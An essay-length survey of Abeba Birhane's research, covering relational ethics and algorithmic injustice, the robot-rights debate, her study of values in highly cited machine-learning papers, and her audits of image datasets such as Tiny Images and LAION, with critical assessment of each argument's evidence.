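# Abeba Birhane's critique of machine-learning values and of the AI alignment debate

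## Relational ethics and the claim that algorithmic bias is an injustice

Abeba Birhane is an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who studies what goes into machine-learning systems and whom those systems harm. She submitted her doctoral thesis at University College Dublin in October 2021, and she founded and leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. According to the lab's *People* page, she has served on the United Nations Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body and Ireland's AI Advisory Council, and was on *TIME* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. With co-authors, she has examined the values expressed in highly cited machine-learning papers and audited large image collections, including those of the non-profit LAION. Her philosophical position is relational ethics, the view that ethics starts from relationships, concrete circumstances and the people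 most harmed, rather than from abstract principles for isolated individuals.

Machine-learning systems find statistical patterns in a training dataset, which is a collection of examples, and use those patterns to sort or predict new cases. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, standard tests with fixed problems and an agreed way of scoring. Algorithmic bias, in the usual sense, is a systematic difference in how a system treats different groups of people, such as an object detector missing dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones. Other terms come from the debate over the future of AI, in which Birhane is a prominent critic. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is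 a key moral priority of our time.

### The argument against the detached knower

Birhane first set out relational ethics in *Algorithmic Injustices*, a workshop paper with the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins. Birhane and Cummins (2019) argued that unfair automated decisions call for rethinking that goes beyond technical repair. Birhane (2021) developed the position fully in *Algorithmic injustice*, published in the journal *Patterns*, where she criticised "rationality". By this she means a view of knowledge that she traces to Descartes and Newton. In this view, the knower stands apart from the world, sets aside emotion and circumstance, and reasons towards truths that hold for everyone at all times.

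Birhane argues that data scientists inherited this picture without examining it. They decide what is worth measuring, and cleaning the data removes much of the context that gave the numbers their meaning. The resulting table is treated as a neutral description, but every description reflects a point of view. In practice, this one reflects the view of the people who build the systems, a group she describes as mainly elite, Western, white and male. Questions that people used to argue over in public, such as who deserves welfare or who counts as employable, become mathematical problems, and engineers treat unjust results as side effects to patch.

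Birhane opposes this with several traditions that treat relations as basic. The Black feminist sociologist Patricia Hill Collins distinguishes book learning from the wisdom people gain by living through oppression, and holds that people test claims to knowledge in dialogue with their community. Birhane takes from her the claim that people harmed by a system are better placed than its designers to recognize the harm. Ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa, holds that a person becomes a person through other people, which the philosopher John Mbiti put as "I am because we are". Enactive cognitive science treats the mind as a living body's active engagement with its surroundings, rather than as a processor of inner symbols, as older theories did. One of its proponents, Hanne De Jaegher, compares knowing to loving because both take place between particular parties and depend on who those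 parties are.

These borrowings serve different purposes, and the practical proposals depend on some more than others. Someone who thinks Descartes was right about the self could still agree that a welfare office should talk to claimants before automating how it handles their claims.

Birhane's first proposal is to begin with the people most affected. Designers would then ask what a tool is for, who benefits and who gets hurt, rather than how to make a dataset representative. She also wants researchers to put understanding before prediction, so that when they find a pattern in social data, they ask what produced it before using it to forecast anyone's behaviour. This is especially important for bias. Birhane argues that the data record a history of unequal treatment, so there is no unbiased version to restore. She therefore rejects the implication of the slogan "bias in, bias out" that a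 correct dataset exists and the actual one deviates from it. Because societies change their minds about what is fair, she treats ethics as ongoing work. She writes that definitions of fairness should stay "partially open", but that this is "not a call to relativism".

### A hiring tool, worked through

Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), discusses a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. According to Birhane, Amazon disbanded the tool in 2018 after discovering that it discriminated against women.

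Suppose 800 men and 200 women of equal ability apply, and the tool shortlists 20 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women, or 160 men and 20 women. A fairness metric, a measure of how a system's results differ across groups, would show the gap. If engineers equalize the rates and keep the shortlist the same length, the tool shortlists 18 per cent of each group, or 144 men and 36 women. Sixteen more women get an interview. This is a real gain, and Birhane grants that such technical repairs can be part of the remedy.

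Under a stricter metric, the tool would have to shortlist equal shares of the men and the women who would do well in the job. To compute it, the engineers must know who would do well, and their evidence is the record of who did well before, at a company where men held most of the posts. The metric's definition of success therefore reflects the history it is meant to correct. Birhane would also object that applicants ranked by software seldom know their score or the reason for it, so they cannot contest it. She would ask why so few women applied, and ten years of résumés might be good evidence on that question.

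Predictive policing adds a feedback loop. Police send officers to a neighbourhood based on a forecast, the officers record more offences there, and the new records feed the next forecast. Equal error rates across neighbourhoods would not stop this loop. Birhane quotes the sociologist Ruha Benjamin on this point. According to *Precision justice*, an article on data and institutions, Benjamin wants tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk, whereas current tools score the risk that individuals pose.

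### How far people can be predicted

Birhane's second argument against such tools would apply even to one trained on spotless data. It appears in "The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity", a 2021 article that is also a chapter of her thesis. She argues that people are complex adaptive systems whose habits form through constant interaction with others and with their surroundings, and that these interactions do not add up in a simple way. She then uses the complexity theorist Paul Cilliers's principle that complexity cannot be compressed, so a model that left nothing out would be no simpler than the thing it modelled. Every usable model therefore leaves something out, and the modeller has no objective way to know which omissions are safe. Birhane concludes that precisely predicting what a person will do is impossible in principle, even with more data and computing power.

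Birhane limits the claim by accepting that one may forecast a person's general tendencies under certain conditions. With that limit, the argument is sound but shows less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a perfect model but reveals little about how good an imperfect one can become. Forecasts of tomorrow's rain are useful even though the atmosphere cannot be modelled completely.

Her empirical evidence bears more directly on the tools in use. She cites a mass collaboration, led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, in which machine-learning researchers used a rich dataset to predict how the lives of children from vulnerable families would turn out. No model was accurate, and the best did only slightly better than a very simple one. The result covers one dataset and the methods of its time, so it cannot establish what is possible in principle, but it is good reason for welfare offices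 to be cautious about such predictions. She also points to work on "performative" prediction, in which a forecast changes its own outcome, as when traffic predictions redirect traffic. A score may therefore be accurate because people acted on it, and a lender who refuses everyone with a low score will never find out which of them would have repaid.

### Robot rights and human welfare

The same view of persons led Birhane into a dispute over whether robots could have rights. In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) answered three writers. The philosopher David Gunkel had argued that refusing to consider rights for machines repeats the reasoning that once excluded slaves and women. Another philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, had tied moral standing to how people perceive and relate to a thing. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, on the opposite side, had said that robots should be slaves.

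Birhane and van Dijk say that all three start in the wrong place. In their view, being human means living an embodied life among others, and artifacts extend that life, as a cane extends a blind person's reach. A robot is therefore not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. Calling it a slave also makes no sense, because slavery dehumanizes people and a robot was never human. They reply to Gunkel that the wrong done to slaves and women was to use them as instruments. Robots are instruments, so listing them alongside slaves and women demeans those people.

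They use Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments to respond to the worry that cruelty to robots is wrong. Milgram's participants believed they were giving a man painful electric shocks. The man was an actor who received no shocks, but some participants suffered badly afterwards. Similarly, they argue, abusing a lifelike robot might harm the abuser or coarsen society, which may have reason to discourage it, but the robot suffers no injustice.

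Their main example is Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user. In October 2019, a delivery robot standing on the curb ramp blocked her way off the road. They write that asking whether a ban would infringe the robot's rights is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim".

Gunkel has also used delivery robots, but to make the contrary case. In the Sentience Institute interview *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), which did not mention Birhane, he said that twelve American states had given such robots the rights of a pedestrian to settle who may use a crosswalk. The states did not decide whether the robots were persons. For Gunkel, a right is a legal tool, a claim or privilege that others must respect, and the law already grants such rights to corporations. He too calls his approach relational, because it is based on how a thing relates to people rather than what it is made of.

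Gunkel has the stronger metaphysical argument about legal rights. If a legislature can give a delivery robot right of way, then robots can hold at least some rights in law. The dispute over moral rights is about what a mind is. Birhane and van Dijk admit that robot rights would be "perfectly legitimate" for anyone who accepts the materialist assumptions of AI research, so their conclusion will persuade only those who share their phenomenology.

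Their concern for the wheelchair user still holds despite Gunkel's point, and may even be strengthened by it, because a robot's right of way benefits the company that owns the robot. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), by Birhane, van Dijk and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, follows this reasoning and adds a legal argument to the earlier one. In a conference abstract of the paper, on We Robot's *Abeba Birhane* (2021) page, the three wrote that corporate rights are the best analogy for robot rights and that the debate should centre on limits for machines. In the published abstract, they warn that robot rights could shield today's AI from legal accountability, though whether they would depends on how legislators draft them.

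Birhane and van Dijk also claim that debating robot rights contributes to harm by shifting attention from people to machines. The cases they cite show deployed systems harming people, but none shows that philosophers' discussions contributed to the harm.

### What the view leaves a designer to decide

Suppose a city is considering software that directs police patrols. Some residents of the most heavily patrolled streets want fewer stops, while their neighbours, who have been burgled twice, want more officers. Both groups are poor, and the decision will affect both. Relational ethics requires the designer to hear them before writing any code, but it does not determine which group should prevail.

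Mimi St Johns presses this objection in *Against Relationality*, a critical reply published in GRACE, a journal edited by Stanford students. St Johns argues that making lived experience the main standard of ethics yields only a "morally ambiguous amalgam" of competing experiences and interests. Lived experience also has no fixed politics. The German writer Ernst Jünger, for example, opposed liberal democracy and built a book on his inner experience of the First World War.

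Birhane says her *Patterns* paper offers no list of solutions, and she faults her field for dismissing criticism that comes without one. She also asks how a data worker could consult communities about harms that may be invisible to both designers and communities, and answers that designers and communities must negotiate such questions repeatedly. Her answer provides a procedure for reaching decisions but no rule for what to decide. Designers who rely on fairness metrics face a similar choice, because those metrics can conflict with one another.

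The claim that the view does without general principles is harder to accept. "Begin with those most harmed" is a general principle, and Birhane applies it to medicine, policing and hiring alike. Following it requires knowing who is most harmed, which often takes counting. St Johns observes that nobody could defend the claim that Black women face the highest rate of pregnancy complications without statistics. She goes too far in saying that Birhane rejects statistics, since the *Patterns* paper relies on measured error rates and on a statistical study of racial bias in a health-care algorithm. But the health-care case is also a reason not to rely too much on testimony, because only a comparison across many patients revealed the pattern.

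Ubuntu raises a related difficulty. St Johns notes that African ethical traditions include norms of their own, such as a belief in patriarchy and natural hierarchy. Kwak and Stefflbauer defend Birhane in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, but they report similar criticisms that people have used ubuntu to justify patriarchal and nationalist practices. Birhane plainly wants none of this. Her reasons for excluding it must come from outside ubuntu, presumably from her feminist sources, and they look very much like a principle of equality.

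Birhane's defenders want to supplement her relational view with principles. Kwak and Stefflbauer want analytic philosophy to provide clear definitions of "harm" and "responsibility" that a regulator could enforce. They draw on the political theorist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a government or an auditor, and face consequences. In *Introduction to GRACE's Discussion of Abeba Birhane's "Algorithmic Injustice"*, Bayrau and Chinganga write as African scientists whom Birhane largely persuaded. They still find it hard to separate relational ethics from the rationality she criticizes, and say they benefit greatly from the Bayesian methods she distrusts. Birhane allows for this difficulty when she says the border between the relational and the rational is fuzzy.

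None of this settles whether bias differs in kind from a system failing at its purpose. Amazon's tool is weak evidence that it does, because marking down able women also hurt Amazon's search for the best recruits. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a harder case, in which a bank's algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. It exists because discrimination in schooling, housing and work has left members of the minority less likely to repay. The algorithm adds to racial inequality in wealth even though it is accurate.

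People disagree over whether to call this bias, and the paper argues against imposing egalitarian definitions of the word, but the injustice does not depend on the label. *Not all biases are bad*, which concerns machine learning in radiology, makes the distinction Birhane needs: a system can be unjust in its objectives whether or not it is biased in the technical sense. *Beyond the Algorithm*, on clinical care in Africa, describes a similar problem, in which a technically defensible recommendation takes no account of a patient's transport or caring duties. Some injustices would therefore remain however accurate a system became, and to that extent Birhane is right.

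An engineer could answer that the bank gave its algorithm too narrow a purpose. If the objective included racial equality in wealth, the gap would again count as a failure that engineers could measure and reduce. But somebody must first decide whether the bank should pursue equality, and how much profit it should give up to do so. Birhane objects that the people who build and buy such systems make that decision, often without noticing, and that the borrowers have no part in it.

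## What highly cited machine-learning papers say they value

Long before a bank or a police force buys a machine-learning system, researchers decide which problems deserve a paper and what counts as a better solution, and engineers build products on the results. Few researchers argue in print that this early work is neutral, but related ideas are common, such as the idea that harm comes from whoever deploys a method with bad data. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and four colleagues, who all contributed equally, tested whether the research is neutral by reading influential papers sentence by sentence. They concluded that the field puts its own technical goals ahead of society's needs and defines those goals in ways that favour people who are already powerful. They presented the final version in 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability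 and transparency in computing.

### How the team read the papers

The sample was the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The team chose highly cited papers because other researchers imitate them. Conference papers are also short, so researchers must choose what to emphasize, and they write to persuade reviewers from their own community. The team read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

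In this study, a value is a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, as speed is in an antelope. The team began with seven labels for ethical principles and user rights, taken from earlier literature, so that they would notice if these were missing from the papers. Then they read ten randomly chosen papers and added a label whenever a sentence presented a new property as desirable. They kept adding labels as they read the full set, agreeing on each one, and were eventually checking every sentence for 75 values. Finally, they merged overlapping labels. "Accuracy" and "state-of-the-art" became part of performance, and eight labels, including "fast", "low cost" and "energy efficiency", became efficiency.

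Pairs of readers annotated 40 per cent of the papers independently and agreed 87.0 per cent of the time. That figure overstates their consistency, because most values are absent from most sentences. Two readers who each marked 10 sentences in 100 at random as praising novelty would still agree on about 82, nearly all of them sentences that neither had marked. The kappa statistic corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance, so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For the values in each paper, kappa was 0.45, which by a common convention is "moderate".

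Single labels are therefore uncertain. One of the team's randomly chosen examples says that the lower layers of a neural network detect simple features, and the team labelled it as valuing simplicity. They read each sentence in context, but another reader might well have given that one no label. The ranking of the values is more reliable, since the readers' agreement about which values were most common was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.

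### What they found

Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96 per cent of the papers. It was followed by generalization, meaning that a method works on new data or tasks (89 per cent), building on past work (88 per cent), quantitative evidence (85 per cent), efficiency (84 per cent) and novelty (77 per cent). None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

The researchers mentioned no societal need in 68 per cent of the papers. In another 17 per cent they named one without explaining how the work would meet it. They gave some explanation in 11 per cent and a rigorous one in 4 per cent. They made no reference to harm in 98 per cent of the papers, mentioned it in one and discussed it in another. A paper about the mathematics of matrices may have little harm to report, but the sample also included work on face-swapping, video synthesis and identifying people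 in images, and the researchers did not mention the well-known dangers of that work either.

The team also recorded who employed and funded the researchers. The share of papers with an author from a Big Tech company, such as Google or Microsoft, rose from 13 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 47 per cent in 2018 and 2019. The share with any tie to such a company, including funding, rose from 21 to 66 per cent. Companies are more prominent in this sample than at the conferences as a whole. In an automated count of 2019 papers cited by Birhane and colleagues, 30 per cent of ICML papers and 35 per cent of NeurIPS papers had company authors, compared with 55 per cent of the 2018 and 2019 papers in their sample.

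### From stated values to centralized power

These percentages don't show who gains from the research, so the team looked at how researchers define and measure each value. They argued that the usual definitions lead to "centralization of power", meaning that benefits and control go to those who already have the most, while the least advantaged are neglected.

Their argument about performance starts with averaging. Researchers usually score a system by the share of cases it gets right, with every case counting equally. A new speech recognizer might be 2 percentage points more accurate than the old one on 90 per cent of recordings, and 10 points less accurate on the other 10 per cent, which come from speakers with a regional accent. The average change is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10, or a gain of 0.8 points. A paper could truthfully report an improvement, even though accuracy fell five times as much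 for the speakers with the accent as it rose for the others. If the two groups counted equally, the average change would be a loss of 4 points. The new system scores worse than the old one whenever the smaller group has more than a sixth of the weight, and the data don't determine what that weight should be.

So averaging involves a choice, as the team says, but whether that choice favours the powerful depends on who is in the smaller group. If the 10 per cent were company directors, equal weighting would favour everyone else. The argument holds only if people who are scarce in the data also lack power, which is often true but has to be checked for each dataset.

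"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" argues that when good results require very large datasets, the advantage goes to those who can afford to collect and process them. It also argues that valuing generalization encourages researchers to build one model for every setting and to assume that the future will resemble the past, including its injustices. This criticism is close to Birhane's case for relational ethics, which starts from concrete circumstances. Researchers prize novelty in techniques but reuse the same datasets for years, and someone who exposes or repairs a harmful dataset gets little credit for originality.

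Birhane and colleagues' argument about efficiency is their most ingenious and the least well supported by the numbers given. An efficient method uses less of some resource, which ought to help people who have little. They argue that researchers mostly use the savings to build bigger systems, as in Jevons's paradox, where using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it. They report that 84 per cent of papers value efficiency but that only 15 per cent of those value requiring few resources. Yet the merged efficiency category already includes low cost, memory efficiency and energy efficiency, all of which involve needing less, so the contrast depends partly on where the team drew the line between labels. One of their own examples is a model with 8.4 times fewer parameters than its rival, which helps a student with one graphics card as well as a large company. Still, they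 found no paper with evidence of efficiency helping people with few resources, and several with evidence of scaling up.

The team describes the growth of company ties as "consistent with" values that centralize power, but leaves it to other writers to claim that companies caused those values. That caution is right, because the data cannot show whether companies changed what researchers value or hired people whose values already suited them.

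"Value-neutral" can also mean either free of all values or free of political ones. If a value is any property that people find desirable, then no research is value-neutral, since every scientist prefers accurate results. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, scope and simplicity among the ordinary values of science, and performance and generalization look much like the first two. Finding performance in 96 per cent of papers and generalization in 89 per cent does not show that machine learning is political. The team draws that conclusion from its reading of how researchers apply those values, and a reader may accept every percentage in the study and still reject the conclusion.

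### How much a hundred papers can support

Birhane and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their sample is small and not random, and reply that qualitative researchers choose information-rich documents and study them in depth. They accept that others might label some sentences differently but expect them to find the same leading values, and they published all their annotations. They also describe their own backgrounds, which include philosophy, robotics and community organizing, so that readers can look for biases the team missed.

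This is a good defence of the method, but it limits the conclusion. The team writes that qualitative analysis concerns "this set of papers", yet concludes that the whole discipline neglects societal needs. The evidence is strong for the most influential work at two conferences but weaker for the thousands of papers that few people cite.

Birhane and her colleagues also tried to automate the annotation. They used their own annotations to train a simple classifier for each value, which judged a sentence by the words in it, and tested it on 300 held-out sentences. They scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the sentences that express the value and wrongly flags few others. F1 was about 0.5 or less for most values and 0 for "unifying ideas". It passed 0.75 for the performance labels, which researchers express in a few stock words such as "accuracy".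 The team took the poor scores as a reason to annotate by hand, but the scores are at least as much a sign of how little training data the classifiers had.

A paper's silence about harm is harder to interpret than a value it expresses. Researchers who leave harm out may not care about it, may have run out of space, or may expect reviewers to see it as a distraction. The team itself says that people write conference papers to please reviewers. The study therefore best measures what the conferences rewarded, under rules they can change.

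In 2020, after the last papers in the sample were published, NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. On its current checklist, printed with *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. They may answer that there are none if they explain why, and the guidelines note that many papers will be foundational research with no particular application. The 98 per cent rate of silence in 2008–2019 is therefore no guide to the rate now. But filling in the checklist does not guarantee much thought. In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), the researchers answered "No", explaining that they had mentioned a benefit and had not addressed any negative impacts. That is only one paper, but Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal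 AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, summarize earlier research on impact statements, which found that authors often opted out or wrote very little, and tended to stress benefits.

Some researchers would defend this on the grounds that their job is to build methods and they have no training in social questions. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, reject that division of labour. They point out that claims about social benefit help researchers to win money and influence, and that nobody holds them to account when the benefit fails to arrive. One of their examples pairs a face-recognition paper, whose authors described its accuracy as close to a human's, with the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Their argument is most persuasive against the 17 per cent of papers in which researchers named a societal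 need but did not explain how their work connected to it. It is less persuasive against a theorist who promised nothing, though Kou and colleagues hold that even theoretical work can make implicit social claims.

### Larger studies since 2022

Two later groups used computers to cover far more papers. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) reduced the 2022 study's list to ten values, including fairness and societal implications, and searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for words that signal each one. Their word lists had F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88, much better than the earlier classifiers, probably in part because ten broad values are easier to tell apart than dozens of narrow ones.

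They found that researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, stress performance, generalizability and novelty, which agrees with the hand-read sample. But researchers who design processors and operating systems also stress performance and efficiency, so these values are not unique to machine learning and cannot by themselves explain its politics. Researchers in fields such as human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing write more about openness and less about efficiency and novelty, which supports the 2022 team's view that a field's values could be different. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, but this may only mean that researchers learned to advertise their work more explicitly. Abstracts are also a poor place to look for discussion of harm, which usually comes at the end of a paper, if at all.

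Markus and colleagues studied how often AI researchers deal with society. They collected 101,919 papers posted between 2014 and 2024 on arXiv, a public repository, and trained a classifier to recognize sentences about ethical values or social problems. They also used a language model to extract each paper's main research question. Only 12 per cent of these questions were about society. The overall level of societal content rose and fell with no clear trend, so there is little sign here that the ethical debates of those years transformed the field.

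The makeup of the teams writing about society did change. Teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers produced 49.0 per cent of the societal sentences in 2014 and 71.2 per cent in 2024. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 25.7 to 3.8 per cent. The computer science and engineering teams' share of all papers hardly changed, so they were probably putting more societal content into each paper. Still, only 8 per cent of their papers had a societal research question, compared with 35 per cent for the teams with social scientists.

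This partly answers the 2022 study, because it shows computer scientists taking up social questions without outside help. But these may not be the questions Birhane would ask, since the classifier counts a sentence about detecting hate speech or reading medical scans in the same way as one about who might suffer from the technology. The classifier's F1 score of 0.93 also came from a fairly easy test, because about half of the annotated sentences were found by searching for words such as "fairness" and "privacy". The papers came from four arXiv categories, one of them devoted to computers and society, so comparing the 12 per cent with the 2022 figures would not show a change over time.

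### Computer vision and surveillance

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), by Birhane, two of her 2022 co-authors and three new colleagues, examined how computer-vision research is taken up outside the laboratory by tracing which patents cite which papers. The 2022 study and its successors did not examine such uptake. The 2023 paper linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, published between 1990 and 2020, to more than 23,000 patents. *Nature* published the study in 2025, and Nature Asia's press release (2025) gives the same headline figures as the 2023 preprint.

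Some of those figures come from reading and others from a keyword search. The team read 100 randomly chosen pairs, each a paper and a patent, from 2010 onwards. In 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents, the technology extracted data about humans. In 71 per cent of the papers and 65 per cent of the patents, the data was about human bodies or body parts, such as faces. Much of the remainder concerned "human spaces", a category that includes homes, streets and offices. Only 1 per cent of each group dealt solely with non-human data. Every paper in this sample had led to a patent, so the percentages describe computer-vision research that somebody hoped to use and may not hold for other research in the field.

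Across the whole collection, the share of patent-cited papers that were cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50 per cent for papers from the 1990s to 79 per cent for those from the 2010s, and the number of such papers rose more than fivefold. Most of that increase reflects growth in the number of papers cited by any patent, which rose 3.5-fold, from 664 to 2,327. The higher share accounts for the rest.

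The share of patents counted as surveillance depends on how the term is defined. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance, at its most general, as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people. Their keyword search counted a patent as surveillance if it contained any of more than fifty words. The list includes "prison", "military" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "street", "ad" and "pedestrian". They tested each word by inspecting ten patents that contained it, and dropped misleading words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. Ten patents is a small sample for testing a word like "hand". Longer patents are also more likely to contain at least one of the words, so if patents grew longer over the decades, the share would have risen for that reason alone.

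A patent for a car that brakes when someone steps into the road is a surveillance patent by this test. The team replies that a technology able to monitor people can make them fearful and guarded whether or not anyone uses it that way. That is plausible for a camera in a public square, but much less so for the car. The figures show convincingly that computer vision is mostly about people and the places they live in, but not that four-fifths of patented research serves the police, the army or advertisers. In a statement from Trinity College Dublin, Birhane goes further than the figures support by contrasting the belief that only a small part of the field is harmful with her finding of "pervasive and normalised surveillance".

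The hand-read documents contain better evidence for her concern. Some patents list border patrol as a use. Researchers also often write "object" when they mean a person. One paper never mentions humans in its text, but tiny lettering in a figure lists "person" and "person sitting" among the objects. In *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, co-author Myra Cheng told 404 Media that this makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences. "Object" is also a convenient technical term for anything a program has to locate, so researchers may not be using it to hide anything, but it has the effect she describes. The team also found no paper or patent among the 200 that guaranteed people exclusive control of the data about them. Many of the documents do not specify where the data would go, so this does not prove that anyone passed it on.

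## What the dataset audits found

Computer-vision researchers mostly gather large collections of photographs from the web, usually without asking the people shown. Birhane has carried out several audits of these datasets, examining as an outsider what they contain and what models trained on them do. Between 2020 and 2024, she and her co-authors moved from auditing a set of 79 million images to auditing one of more than 2 billion. They found demeaning material in every dataset, but the evidence is weaker for their best-known claim, that the problem gets worse as datasets grow.

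### Slurs as labels in Tiny Images

Researchers at MIT and New York University introduced 80 Million Tiny Images in 2006 to help train programs that recognize objects. According to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*, they copied more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, then automatically downloaded pictures for each noun from search engines and used the noun as their label. The nouns included slurs, which a dictionary has good reason to list because people use them. Searches for those slurs returned photographs of people, which went into the dataset with the slurs as labels.

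Prabhu and Birhane exposed these labels in *Large image datasets* (2020). Nearly 2,000 images had one racial slur as their label, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and others had labels such as "child molester". After the press reported the findings, the creators apologized and permanently withdrew the dataset. They explained that the images were too numerous and, at 32 pixels square, too small for people to recognize their contents reliably. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) treats the case as a limit of big data, because a few bad samples can cancel the advantage of size. The creators also asked other researchers to delete their copies, but they had no way to enforce this, and researchers had already drawn smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10 from the collection.

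In the same paper, Prabhu and Birhane examined a widely used subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger images that also takes its categories from WordNet. Face-detection software found people in 83,436 of the subset's more than one million images. They used automated nudity scores to choose five clothing categories, such as bikinis and miniskirts, and searched those by hand. They confirmed 62 misogynistic images, including photographs taken up women's skirts and photographs of women on beaches taken without their knowledge.

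The 62 images are a tiny share of the dataset, but the women in them matter more than the share. Prabhu and Birhane report that they used a commercial face-search engine to identify some of these women, including teachers and doctors. A blackmailer could do the same, even if no model ever misclassified anyone. They also point out that a Creative Commons licence, which many dataset builders rely on, covers copyright and does not show that the person photographed consented. Their remedies include blurring faces, requiring ethics boards to review large datasets, and replacing images with new ones whose subjects consent and are paid. They worry that this last remedy would mostly recruit people who need the money.

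### How a caption filter chooses

In 2021, LAION released LAION-400M, a list of 413.9 million links to images, each with a caption. LAION took the links and captions from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages. The captions were "alt text", which website owners are supposed to write so that software can describe pictures to blind people. Much alt text is careless or unrelated to the picture, so LAION used a model to discard captions that matched their images poorly.

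That model was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers and a caption into another list of the same length. The match between lists **a** and **b** is their cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The denominator treats each list as an arrow in space and multiplies the arrows' lengths. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Real captions score far lower, and LAION kept every pair that reached 0.3.

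Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, tested this cut-off by writing two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP gave a score of 0.28 to the caption describing a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag, and 0.31 to the one describing a photograph of a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the American flag. The filter would therefore discard the accurate caption and keep the demeaning one.

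The researchers blame CLIP's gender bias, but the two captions differ in more than the word "housewife". The demeaning one also mentions the smile and the orange suit, which are both in the picture and may have raised its score. A fairer comparison would have described a smiling astronaut in an orange jumpsuit. The Barack Obama example is harder to explain this way. A caption calling him an illegal president born in Kenya passed the cut-off, while a plain description of him as a former president failed. These examples show that the filter can score a false caption above a true one, but they can't show how often this happens, because the researchers made up the captions.

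Birhane and her co-authors also searched LAION-400M. Innocent queries in its public search tool, including words for female relatives, returned pornography. To check that the search tool wasn't causing this, they counted captions containing particular words. Of 34,516 captions with "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 34.1 per cent had one of seven mostly sexual terms in the caption or web address, as did 28.2 per cent of captions with "Latina". LAION had estimated that less than 1 per cent of the whole dataset was unsafe for work.

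The keyword count is crude. One of the seven terms was "hot", which a simple text search can also find inside "photo" or "hotel". LAION had labeled 9,327 of the 11,782 flagged "Desi" images as unlikely to be unsafe, so either its labels missed many unsafe images or the keyword search caught many harmless ones. The counts alone don't show which, though the search results suggest that the labels missed many unsafe images.

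Birhane and colleagues add that OpenAI had warned against untested uses in its documentation for CLIP. They also note that LAION said $5,000 would pay for at least another billion pairs, while careful filtering takes specialist tools and human reviewers, who may find the work distressing. Researchers who value scale, a common value in influential machine-learning papers, can therefore enlarge a dataset for less than it costs to check it.

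### Whether hateful text grows with scale

By 2022, LAION had published a far larger collection, LAION-5B, which includes 2.32 billion English pairs called LAION-2B-en. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared this English subset with LAION-400M. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger, and ran them through pysentimiento, an open-source program trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gave each caption separate scores from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. A caption failed if any of its scores was above 0.5.

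The failure rate was 0.298 per cent in LAION-400M and 0.344 per cent in LAION-2B-en. The researchers describe this as an increase of nearly 12 per cent, a cautious relative figure that compares the top of the likely range for the smaller dataset (0.304) with the bottom of the range for the larger (0.341). The central estimates give a relative rise of about 15 per cent. In absolute terms, the rate rose by 0.046 percentage points, from 298 to 344 failing captions in every 100,000. These rates imply about 1.2 million failing captions in LAION-400M and 8 million in LAION-2B-en, a difference that is mostly due to the larger dataset having 5.6 times as many captions.

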